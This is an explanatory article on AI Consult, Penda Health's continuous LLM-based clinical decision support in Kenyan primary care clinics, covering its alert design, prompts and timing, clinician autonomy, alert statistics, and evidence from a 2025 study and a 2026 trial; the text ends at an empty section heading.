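# Continuous AI advice in clinical practice: supervision and clinician autonomy

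## What is continuous AI advice, and what does it ask of a clinician?

Continuous AI advice is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations during care. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to read clinical notes and write advice. The LLM runs in the background of the electronic medical record, the software in which clinicians write notes, order tests and prescribe. It comments at each decision point of every visit, whether or not the clinician asks. The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its makers say it supervises clinicians without undermining their autonomy.

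NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (July 2026) describes a visit to Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Kenya. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they see patients independently. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a congenital heart defect. She referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication. Njeri said the child "would have just gone home" without the alert.

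The model could pick out the heart rate from the record, but the whoosh was not recorded there, and a clinician had to find it with a stethoscope. Njeri could also have closed the box and carried on. News stories tend to pick memorable cases, and her general estimate of the tool is more modest. She finds about half of its recommendations helpful, and the other half less helpful but seldom wrong.

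Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how the tool works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Most of them work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. When the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the model all the visit's notes so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green signals no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or override the advice, which means deciding not to follow it.

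OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reproduces one such exchange. A clinician had diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The model's response flagged anaemia as missing from the diagnosis and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses and kept bacterial tonsillitis, although a streptococcus test was negative. The response had not mentioned that test result.

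### Penda's three systems

Before adopting continuous advice, Penda introduced an electronic record for all visits in 2017 and built decision trees into it in 2019 and 2020. These were fixed rules that showed the clinician a reminder for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. The reminders' share of that rise is unknown, and probably smaller than the figures suggest, because the 40% is a national baseline and Penda was running other quality improvement work at the same time. Each rule helped only with the condition it was written for, while Penda's clinicians see patients of every age with nearly every kind of complaint, and a large gap remained in their history taking, diagnosis and management.

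In February 2024 Penda added an LLM, which does not need a separate rule for each condition, to the record. This first version of AI Consult gave on-request advice, which the system produces only when the clinician asks for it. The clinician pressed a button, chose a type of feedback (a long consultation, a short summary, a management plan or, from September, a critique of the notes) and read the reply. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too few notes to judge. These scores are reassuring, although the auditors worked for the organisation that had built the tool. They also noticed many cases in which the clinician did not act on correct, usable advice.

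The second version, from January 2025, removed the button and ran in the background of every visit. In the 2025 study it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. Findings about the quality of its advice therefore apply to an older model, but those about how busy clinicians treat pop-ups should stay relevant for longer.

### Why clinicians left on-request advice unused

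Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, used system logs to study how often clinicians pressed the button. Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 (21.7%) of the 258,106 visits to Penda's clinics between 1 February and 1 October 2024. Monthly use rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months, helped by repeated training and support from colleagues.

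Korom and colleagues give a higher figure for the same version, about 60% of visits, but do not say which months it covers. Their figure may be higher because use kept rising after October 2024, or because it counts uses rather than visits. Clinicians sometimes pressed the button more than once in a visit, and the 20,085 uses in September equal roughly 60% of an average month's visits. The logs are the stronger evidence, but on either figure, at least four in ten visits had no AI review.

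Dislike of the tool does not seem to be the reason. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, though only those who had chosen to ask could rate a reply. Obong’o and colleagues used interviews, observation and group discussion with 42 staff members to find out more. Some said the network failed or the record froze. Nine thought the tool could lengthen a consultation, while thirteen said it saved them the time they used to spend seeking a colleague's opinion. Seven recalled early scepticism, or fear that the tool would replace them. But clinicians first had to decide whether a case called for help, and if it looked familiar, they might never open the tool. Six said they kept it for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten said they used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision.

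From this, Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to underuse on-request advice because they are overconfident. This is their interpretation of the interviews. They did not measure confidence or check whether visits without advice contained more errors, so some clinicians may have been right to skip the tool for a simple cold. On-request advice has a problem whether or not clinicians are overconfident, because people ask for help when they suspect that something is wrong, and the errors that most need a second look are the ones they do not suspect. Njeri thought the boy had a cold, so she would have had no reason to press a button for advice.

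Workload matters too. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. Physicians in a busy emergency department had to open the tool to get its advice. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held through an eight-hour shift, the odds at the end would be about 7% of the odds at the start.

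Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but a department that fills up during the day could produce the same pattern within a shift, and the fall from the first week to the last may have a different cause, such as novelty wearing off. The physicians did not abandon the tool altogether, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. At Penda, where trainers and colleagues encouraged use, it rose over the months. In both places, though, the advice reached the patient only if the clinician had some doubt and some spare time at the same moment. Continuous advice removes that condition, along with the clinician's choice about whether to consult the software.

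### How much the software may do by itself

Dropping the button did not give AI Consult any power to act. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale of five levels for the authority of clinical AI:

| Level | Name | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system supplies information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends |
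| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares an action, and a clinician must authorise it for that case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system acts within limits, without authorisation case by case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages care and adapts as it goes |

The levels apply to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. By these definitions, AI Consult is at A1 because it writes recommendations and the clinician makes any change to the record. OpenAI has mentioned a possible successor, an agent that takes actions in the record once a clinician confirms them, which would be at A2. Liu and Liu think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a tool, and they do not treat the higher levels as a goal.

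LLM tools inside the medical record are also in use outside Kenya, and they differ in how much of their advice clinicians request and how much arrives unrequested. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR at Stanford Medicine in the United States. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. They can open a chat tab in the record and ask about a patient's whole history, so this part of the system is on-request. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had trained to use it, and they held 23,000 sessions in the first three months. They most often asked for a summary. Summaries contained an estimated average of 0.73 statements that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. In its training video, Stanford stresses that users must verify the output before basing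 a decision on it.

Stanford has also built seven automations, fixed combinations of prompts and data that can run on a schedule or after a trigger. Some screen patients for transfer or look for infections after surgery. The automations come closer to continuous advice because nobody has to ask, but each performs one set task, while AI Consult comments on the visit from history to treatment. According to the textbook chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, "Chart with Art" from Epic, a large American vendor of medical records, can query clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. That would be A2 if a clinician must approve each order. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored a later trial of AI Consult, told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool globally.

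The scale is useful for deciding who acts, but a tool at a low level can still require a lot from the clinician. A1 can include both a reference program that a doctor opens twice a week and a pop-up that blocks the next step until the doctor acknowledges it.

### Four parts of clinician autonomy

There is a good case for giving clinical officers more supervision. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), the report of the later trial, points out that clinical officers often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult. Njeri compared the tool to "having a superior" who tells her when she could do better.

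Korom and colleagues say that AI Consult provides "lightweight supervision that improved care without undermining clinician autonomy". They call it both an empowering tool and a mechanism of quality assurance, which is an organisation's work to check that care meets its standard and to correct care that does not. Trial evidence supports the claim that the tool improved care, at least for the quality of clinicians' decisions. The claim about autonomy is an interpretation. The survey questions they describe asked clinicians about quality of care, satisfaction and whether they would recommend the tool, and none of these measures autonomy. OpenAI funded the study.

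Their design goals do include autonomy in the narrow sense that the system recommends and the clinician makes every final decision. More broadly, clinician autonomy means authority over decisions and freedom to exercise independent judgement. It has at least four parts: authority over the final decision, freedom from interruption, freedom from being scored, and the capacity to reason unaided. A tool that preserves one of these can still damage another.

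Authority over the final decision means that the clinician decides the diagnosis and treatment and may override advice. AI Consult formally preserves this authority, since a clinician can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. But quality assurance exists to correct substandard care, and an ignored red alert looks like substandard care to a manager. When Penda found that clinicians often did not act on alerts that its reviewers considered generally good, it began a campaign to change their behaviour. Penda may well have been right about most of those alerts, but clinicians are less free to override advice if the organisation treats each override as a lapse. Clinicians can also give up this authority through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

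Freedom from interruption is the ability to question and examine a patient without being distracted by software. It conflicts with supervision because a system that checks every decision has more chances to catch errors, but also more chances to interrupt unnecessarily, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. Too many unhelpful alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore useful alerts too, and supervision fails along with autonomy. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, uses "digital servitude" for the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented digital systems and repetitive digital work, yet also favours deliberate friction at high-risk moments. The disagreement is mostly about which interruptions are justified. One answer is Penda's division between an optional yellow bell and a compulsory red pop-up.

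A clinician who is free from being scored can weigh advice without their reaction counting towards a performance measure. Continuous advice makes scoring easy because it leaves a log of every alert and what the clinician did next. Penda's managers used that log to calculate a left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red, and showed individual clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. This is an obvious use of the data, since an organisation has to find poor care before it can correct it. But it means that clinicians are, in effect, graded on whether their decisions match the model's opinion. The on-request version could not have supported such a ranking across all visits, because it produced advice only when someone pressed the button.

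The capacity to reason unaided is the ability to reach a sound judgement when the tool is wrong or unavailable, as the first version sometimes was when Penda's internet connection failed. Quality assurance can easily miss a loss of this capacity because it reviews the finished record, where a diagnosis the clinician got right alone looks the same as one the clinician corrected after a red alert. Jialin Liu, writing about generative AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, warns that the burden of verifying AI output may draw physicians' attention away from independent reasoning and contribute to deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool that performs it. Korom and colleagues instead expect clinicians to learn from the alerts, and one clinician told Obong'o and colleagues that the tool "doesn't limit your thinking". Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence, and they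 found little published work on what happens to the quality of clinicians' care when an organisation withdraws such a tool.

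## When does the system interrupt the clinician?

AI Consult reviews every visit, but Penda designed it to interrupt the clinician only when the model finds a serious risk. Korom and colleagues report that the model's first response in at least one category was red in 35% to 45% of visits during the 2025 study, so at least one visit in three included a red pop-up.

The software calls the model whenever a clinician leaves any of five parts of the record: the chief complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the investigations (laboratory tests and scans), the diagnosis, and the medications. Clinicians with the tool received 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, an average of between seven and eight per visit. The average is above five because the software calls the model again when a clinician goes back and changes an entry.

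### What the model reads

Each call starts a new conversation with GPT-4o and contains two messages, one with Penda's instructions for that part of the visit and one with the patient's data, without names or other identifiers. When the call is about vital signs, the data include little beyond the patient's age, sex, measurements and complaint. By the time the clinician prescribes, they also include the notes, test results, diagnosis, medications and referrals. Neither message includes the model's earlier advice, which may be why one clinician complained in the study's survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

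Korom and colleagues publish all five sets of instructions, or prompts. Each describes the setting, defines the three colours, adds some guidance and gives worked examples with the answer the model should return. Penda did not train its own model, so it relied entirely on these prompts to adapt a general-purpose LLM to a Kenyan clinic.

The examples in the diagnosis prompt illustrate the grading. In the red one, a 35-year-old woman has a fever, flank pain and signs of infection in her urine, and the clinician has diagnosed a simple bladder infection. The model should respond that a kidney infection fits better. In the yellow one, a 16-year-old has mild tenderness in the lower right abdomen and a diagnosis of appendicitis. This is plausible but unconfirmed, so the model should suggest an ultrasound or a surgeon's opinion. In the green one, the diagnosis of a bladder infection matches both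 the symptoms and the urine test.

Some of the guidance is specific to the local setting. The treatment prompt rules out co-trimoxazole as a first choice for urinary infections because of the drug's role in managing tuberculosis. It also states that Zefcolin is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin antibiotic, presumably because the model had treated it as one.

The model must return exactly one colour, even if the visit has several problems of different severity. For the later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a version-controlled prompt and a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and a low value makes the same notes more likely to get the same colour each time. This consistency is useful for a trial, but the model can still give the same wrong colour repeatedly.

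### Getting the timing right

Penda first considered calling the model only when the patient went to another part of the clinic, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back because of a pop-up was uncomfortable. Penda therefore moved the call to when the clinician leaves a field.

The new trigger also had a fault, which could cause repeated alerts. If a red pop-up about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it triggered a check of the notes too, so the software sent them to the model unfinished. The model could then return red because the notes were incomplete, and acknowledging that alert triggered another check. Korom and colleagues call this a "painful cycle" of clinically inappropriate alerts. The engineers stopped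 it by changing the trigger to ignore acknowledgements.

Penda's staff saw advice arriving too late to use when they sat with clinicians at every clinic during the first month, a problem that testing had not revealed. The rollout had increased the number of simultaneous calls, which slowed the responses. After Penda rewrote the code, responses took under three seconds on average. That is fast enough for most purposes, but some responses may still have been slow, and one clinician asked in the later survey for more speed and for red alerts to come before the others.

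Speed also affected Penda's choice of model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do better on difficult cases, but Penda judged that late advice would be less useful than slightly weaker advice that arrived on time.

The first interface had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell so that the system could show a moderate concern without interrupting. Clinicians also couldn't tell whether an empty screen meant that the model had found nothing or was still working, so some stopped and waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick as a progress indicator to tell them they could carry on, although clinicians may read more into it than that.

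Software could not solve one timing problem. Some clinicians were used to writing up a visit afterwards, so a patient could be collecting medicines before the model had received the prescription. Penda coached them to type during the visit and to wait for the check before taking the next step, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge was a major change for some. Their paper presents AI Consult as a tool that fits into clinicians' workflow. It probably did for many, but these clinicians had to change how they worked to suit it. An account of how much the system interrupts should include this change as well as the pop-ups.

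### Penda's standard, in the prompt

Penda decided what counts as red partly on medical grounds and partly on what it could reasonably expect from its staff. It used worked examples to make sure that missing vital signs would produce a red alert, reasoning that nobody can safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. In early testing, the model also returned red for many gaps in the medical history. Penda's team thought these alerts "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how its clinicians document a visit, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The prompt for clinical notes now tells the model not to return red for tangential gaps, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

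Other adjustments followed complaints from clinicians. OpenAI mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda also stopped the model from asking for tests that its clinics cannot do. These changes seem to have helped. Clinicians gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks, though they rated only one response in eight.

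A colour therefore reflects how far a visit departs from Penda's standard, which is lower than ideal care on some points and quite strict on others. For example, if a patient with a cough has an abnormal blood count, and the clinician correctly diagnoses bronchitis but does not list the anaemia, the diagnosis prompt tells the model to return red. The prompt has an explicit instruction about anaemia but none about a negative streptococcus test, which may be why the model flagged only the anaemia in the tonsillitis case.

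There is nothing wrong with an employer setting the standard. A clinic with a queue of patients cannot take a textbook history from each of them, and any supervisor has to decide which faults are worth raising. However, a clinician who sees a red pop-up may not be able to tell whether it reflects medical evidence, a Penda policy or a mistake by the model, and these call for different responses. For instance, a clinician could reasonably dispute a policy at a staff meeting, but not ignore it while seeing a patient.

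Setting a threshold in words is also less precise than setting a numerical one. Many conventional prediction tools produce a score, and the designer can raise or lower the cut-off, but Penda has to rewrite its instructions and check the effect. The vital-signs prompt, for example, contradicts itself. It lists a breathing complaint with no recorded respiratory rate or oxygen level under yellow, but the same omission is red in a later line and in the worked example of a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing.

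Adding a line for every exception has drawbacks too. Obong'o and colleagues report that when Penda built the first version of the tool, its technology team found that overly extensive instructions made the model's responses less flexible and less accurate. With enough added lines, the tool would become as narrow as Penda's old decision trees. Changing the model could also shift the threshold, even if the instructions stayed the same, because another model may apply "serious or critical omission" more or less strictly.

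### The arithmetic of alerts

Three measures describe how well alerts identify errors. Here, "true alert" means an alert raised during a visit with an error, and "false alert" means one raised during a visit without an error.

- Sensitivity is the share of errors that the system catches: true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed errors).
- Specificity is the share of error-free visits that it leaves alone: error-free visits without an alert ÷ all error-free visits.
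- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right: true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts).

The following example uses illustrative numbers that do not describe AI Consult. It compares a system that raises alerts readily with a stricter one over 1,000 visits, 200 of which contain an error.

| | Readier to alert | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 45% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
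| True alerts | 140 | 90 |
| False alerts | 160 | 40 |
| Missed errors | 60 | 110 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 69% |

The stricter system gives clinicians 120 fewer false alerts but misses 50 more errors. If clinicians read every alert with the same care, the choice depends on whether catching one more error is worth 2.4 more false alerts. In a clinic where an error can leave meningitis untreated, many people would accept the extra false alerts.

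But clinicians do not read every alert with the same care, and alert fatigue can reverse the result. Suppose clinicians act on 80% of the stricter system's true alerts, which corrects 72 errors. If the other system's extra false alerts make them impatient, and they act on only half of its true alerts, it corrects 70 errors while interrupting more than twice as often.

The same system also gives a larger share of false alerts to a clinician who makes fewer errors. If only 50 of the 1,000 visits contain an error, the system with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity produces 35 true alerts and 190 false ones, and its positive predictive value falls from 47% to 16%. A skilled clinician may find the tool a nuisance for this reason alone. A threshold that suits a clinic in its first month may also become too sensitive if its clinicians start making fewer errors.

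Penda's two kinds of alert ease the trade-off because an uncertain concern can go to the yellow bell, where a false alarm disrupts the clinician little. But useful advice sent there may go unopened, as Njeri's yellow alert about the baby's heart could have.

### What older alerts taught hospitals

Hospitals had this problem long before LLMs, with drug-ordering software that warns clinicians about allergies, doses and interactions, usually by applying fixed rules. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and that alerts in ordering systems had a low positive predictive value. When most alerts are irrelevant, a careful clinician will override most of them, so a high override rate does not by itself show carelessness. However, frequent irrelevant alerts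 do create a risk of alert fatigue.

Making alerts less intrusive may not solve the problem, because clinicians can easily miss a quiet one. In the review, studies of both interruptive and passive alerts had positive results, but only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of reminders to help patients stop smoking, found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to others. It also found that postponing an alert saved no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back. It suggests showing an alert at most two or three times per visit. A similar limit might suit AI Consult, which rechecks the record after each change and can return red again.

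The alternative is to make an alert harder to dismiss. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes a soft stop, which usually only requires the user to acknowledge the alert, from a hard stop, which prevents the user from going ahead. Some hard stops let the user continue after a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist. AI Consult's red pop-up is a soft stop because the clinician has to click, and perhaps read, but does not have to agree.

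Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of a stronger interruption that its researchers ran in 2006 and 2007. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual pharmacist check or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked an order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

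The new stop worked very well by the trial's own measure, which was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did so after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the stop and 13.5% in the comparison group. But four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed, and the university's review board ended the trial after about six months, though none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

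The measure counted a reorder as a failure of the alert even when the clinician was right to reorder the drug. Some patients, including some with HIV, have good reason to take both drugs, and about 300 a year were still receiving the combination at two of the system's hospitals. Penda's left-in-red rate can have the same weakness.

Brian Strom, who led the work, called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter. If a near-mandatory stop caused delays even for this interaction, it would be hard to defend one for AI Consult, where red covers anything from possible meningitis to an unrecorded respiratory rate. Four delays are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the trial tested a crude rule that could not account for the patient's circumstances. An LLM should do better because it can read the notes, but one Penda clinician complained of getting red for prescribing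 injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Given this history, Penda's choice of a soft stop looks right, at least while the model makes such mistakes.

### How far to trust each colour

Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the judgement of physicians who knew nothing about the tool and used the records to rate a random sample of the visits. The comparison uses the last colour in each category and includes visits in shadow mode, in which the system logged its responses without showing them to the clinician. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

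| Category | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, where the differences between them are too large to put down to chance, but they are almost uninformative for investigations. Few visits ended red in that category, so the red figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 19.9% to 41.1%), but the yellow and green figures are based on many more visits and are practically the same. The physicians agreed with one another about investigations at least as well as about the other categories, so disagreement among them is not an obvious explanation. GPT-4o may have been poor at judging which tests a patient needed.

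The 46.2% figure may understate how often a red alert about a diagnosis is right when it first appears, and should not be read as the alert's positive predictive value. When a clinician corrects a problem, the software calls the model again and the colour usually changes, so many of the best red alerts no longer count as red by the end of the visit. The alerts that stay red include some that the clinician rejected for good reason.

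The later trial's results are more favourable. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in 42.4%. They considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and were neutral on the rest. These results are compatible with the colour table because the physicians were rating the advice, not whether the clinician had made a serious error. Advice to record a child's respiratory rate, for example, is safe and appropriate either way. But alert fatigue depends on whether the advice was worth stopping for, and a panel can approve of much advice that a busy clinician would rather not have had to click through.

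The green tick deserves the most caution. Physicians found errors in one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans that ended green. The study's results imply a diagnostic error in roughly three in ten visits overall, so a green tick reduces the chance of one by about a third. That is useful, but far from enough to rule out an error.

Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis contained an error was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement would also make the colours look less informative than they are. On the other hand, the physicians and the model both worked from the record, so neither could detect a symptom that the clinician never asked about, and both could approve a tidy note that left it out.

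The rates are also specific to the version of GPT-4o that the study used, which OpenAI dates to August 2024, and a newer model would probably do better. When Korom and colleagues had o3, a later OpenAI model, rate the same records, it agreed with a physician to within one point more often than two physicians agreed with each other, in all four categories. Any replacement model would need its own table of rates, since clinicians cannot tell from the tick how often it is wrong.

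Penda introduced the tick so that clinicians would stop waiting, but its diagnosis prompt defines green to mean the clinician "may safely proceed", and some clinicians seem to take it as approval. One survey respondent wrote that the tool helps people know "when they are on the right track", and Njeri told NPR that she likes getting a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down". The evidence from GPT-4o suggests that a clinician who doubts a diagnosis should not dismiss that doubt because the tick is green.

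## Does continuous advice improve care?

In both of Penda's studies of continuous advice, physicians rated the recorded decisions of clinicians with AI Consult more highly than those of clinicians without it. Neither study found a clear benefit to patients' health. Any benefit may have been too small to detect, or the tool may have improved the records more than the care.

### The 2025 quality improvement study

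Penda ran the first study from 30 January to 18 April 2025, while introducing the tool. It randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have access. Some clinicians left before the study started, and it compared 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

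The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common, in relative terms, with the tool. Korom and colleagues also report a number needed to treat of 18.1 for diagnosis, which is the number of visits that must have the tool to prevent one error. One in 18.1 is about 5.5%, so the error rate fell by about 5.5 percentage points. Dividing 5.5 by 0.16 gives an error rate of about 34.5% without the tool. The table uses the same calculation for the other categories, so its error rates are approximate.

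| Category | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11.3 | 27.8% | 19.0% |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 27.8 | 34.9% | 31.3% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18.1 | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 13.9 | 56.6% | 49.4% |

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool, which is cheap, would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of them. But by the same ratings, about half of the treatment plans still contained an error when the clinician had the tool. Many of these errors were probably harmless, because the treatment score covered patient education and follow-up instructions as well as drugs.

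When Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed, but the reduction for history fell to 25% and the one for investigations was no longer statistically significant. In the first month, before the main period, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically significant. Penda then sped up the software and began its campaign to get clinicians to act on alerts, so the headline figures reflect the combined effect of the tool and the campaign.

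### Better care or better notes?

The physicians had training and shared examples, but their agreement on what counted as an error was low in every category (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect). Random disagreement affects both groups and tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

A preference the physicians shared would be a more serious problem. They saw only the record, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more in it. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Suppose a clinician asks whether a child has been vomiting but does not write down the answer. A physician reading the record may count this as a gap in the history. If an alert prompts the clinician to add the answer, the physician has no error to count, but the child's care is the same. This could happen most easily in history-taking,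 where the ratings also improved most.

Fuller notes probably do not explain the whole effect, because inappropriate medications were also less common with the tool. In visits with at least one red response about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5%, about twice the reduction across all visits. This larger reduction is consistent with clinicians correcting decisions after an alert.

Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models rate the records, and their ratings showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that clinicians may have been revising their notes to satisfy a similar model. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

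OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Blind rating protects the scores from this conflict of interest, but the conflict could still have influenced the choice of what to measure.

The study also followed up patients by telephone after eight days. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up data, so this result is weak evidence either way.

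### The 2026 trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), had patients' health as its main outcome. It is more independent than the first study, but not completely. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

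The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same medical record without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two physicians independently decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

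Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The estimated absolute difference is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

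NPR described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily conclude that fewer patients in the tool's group had a treatment failure, but the number was slightly higher.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The researchers randomised clinicians, who differ in where they work and how many patients they see, so some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, Pipeline had 90 with and 585 without, and Kawangware had 329 with and 24 without.

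This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker. The table below uses the real patient numbers from two clinics but invented failure rates. It assumes the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 patients | 3% of 1,088 patients |
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 patients | 0.75% of 90 patients |
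| Both clinics together | 2.2% of 986 patients | 2.8% of 1,178 patients |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most patients with the tool were at the clinic where failure was more common. Adjusting for clinic removes this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis and is the better guide. Uneven numbers per clinic are a likely reason for the reversal, but the adjustment also accounts for differences between individual clinical officers, which may have contributed. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of them all.

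The result is also slightly less certain because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other. These are small shares of the total, but each group had only about 100 failures, so a few dozen unknown outcomes could noticeably change the result.

The trial therefore provides no good evidence that the tool reduced treatment failure. It does not show that the tool had no effect, either.

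### Better ratings, unchanged prescribing

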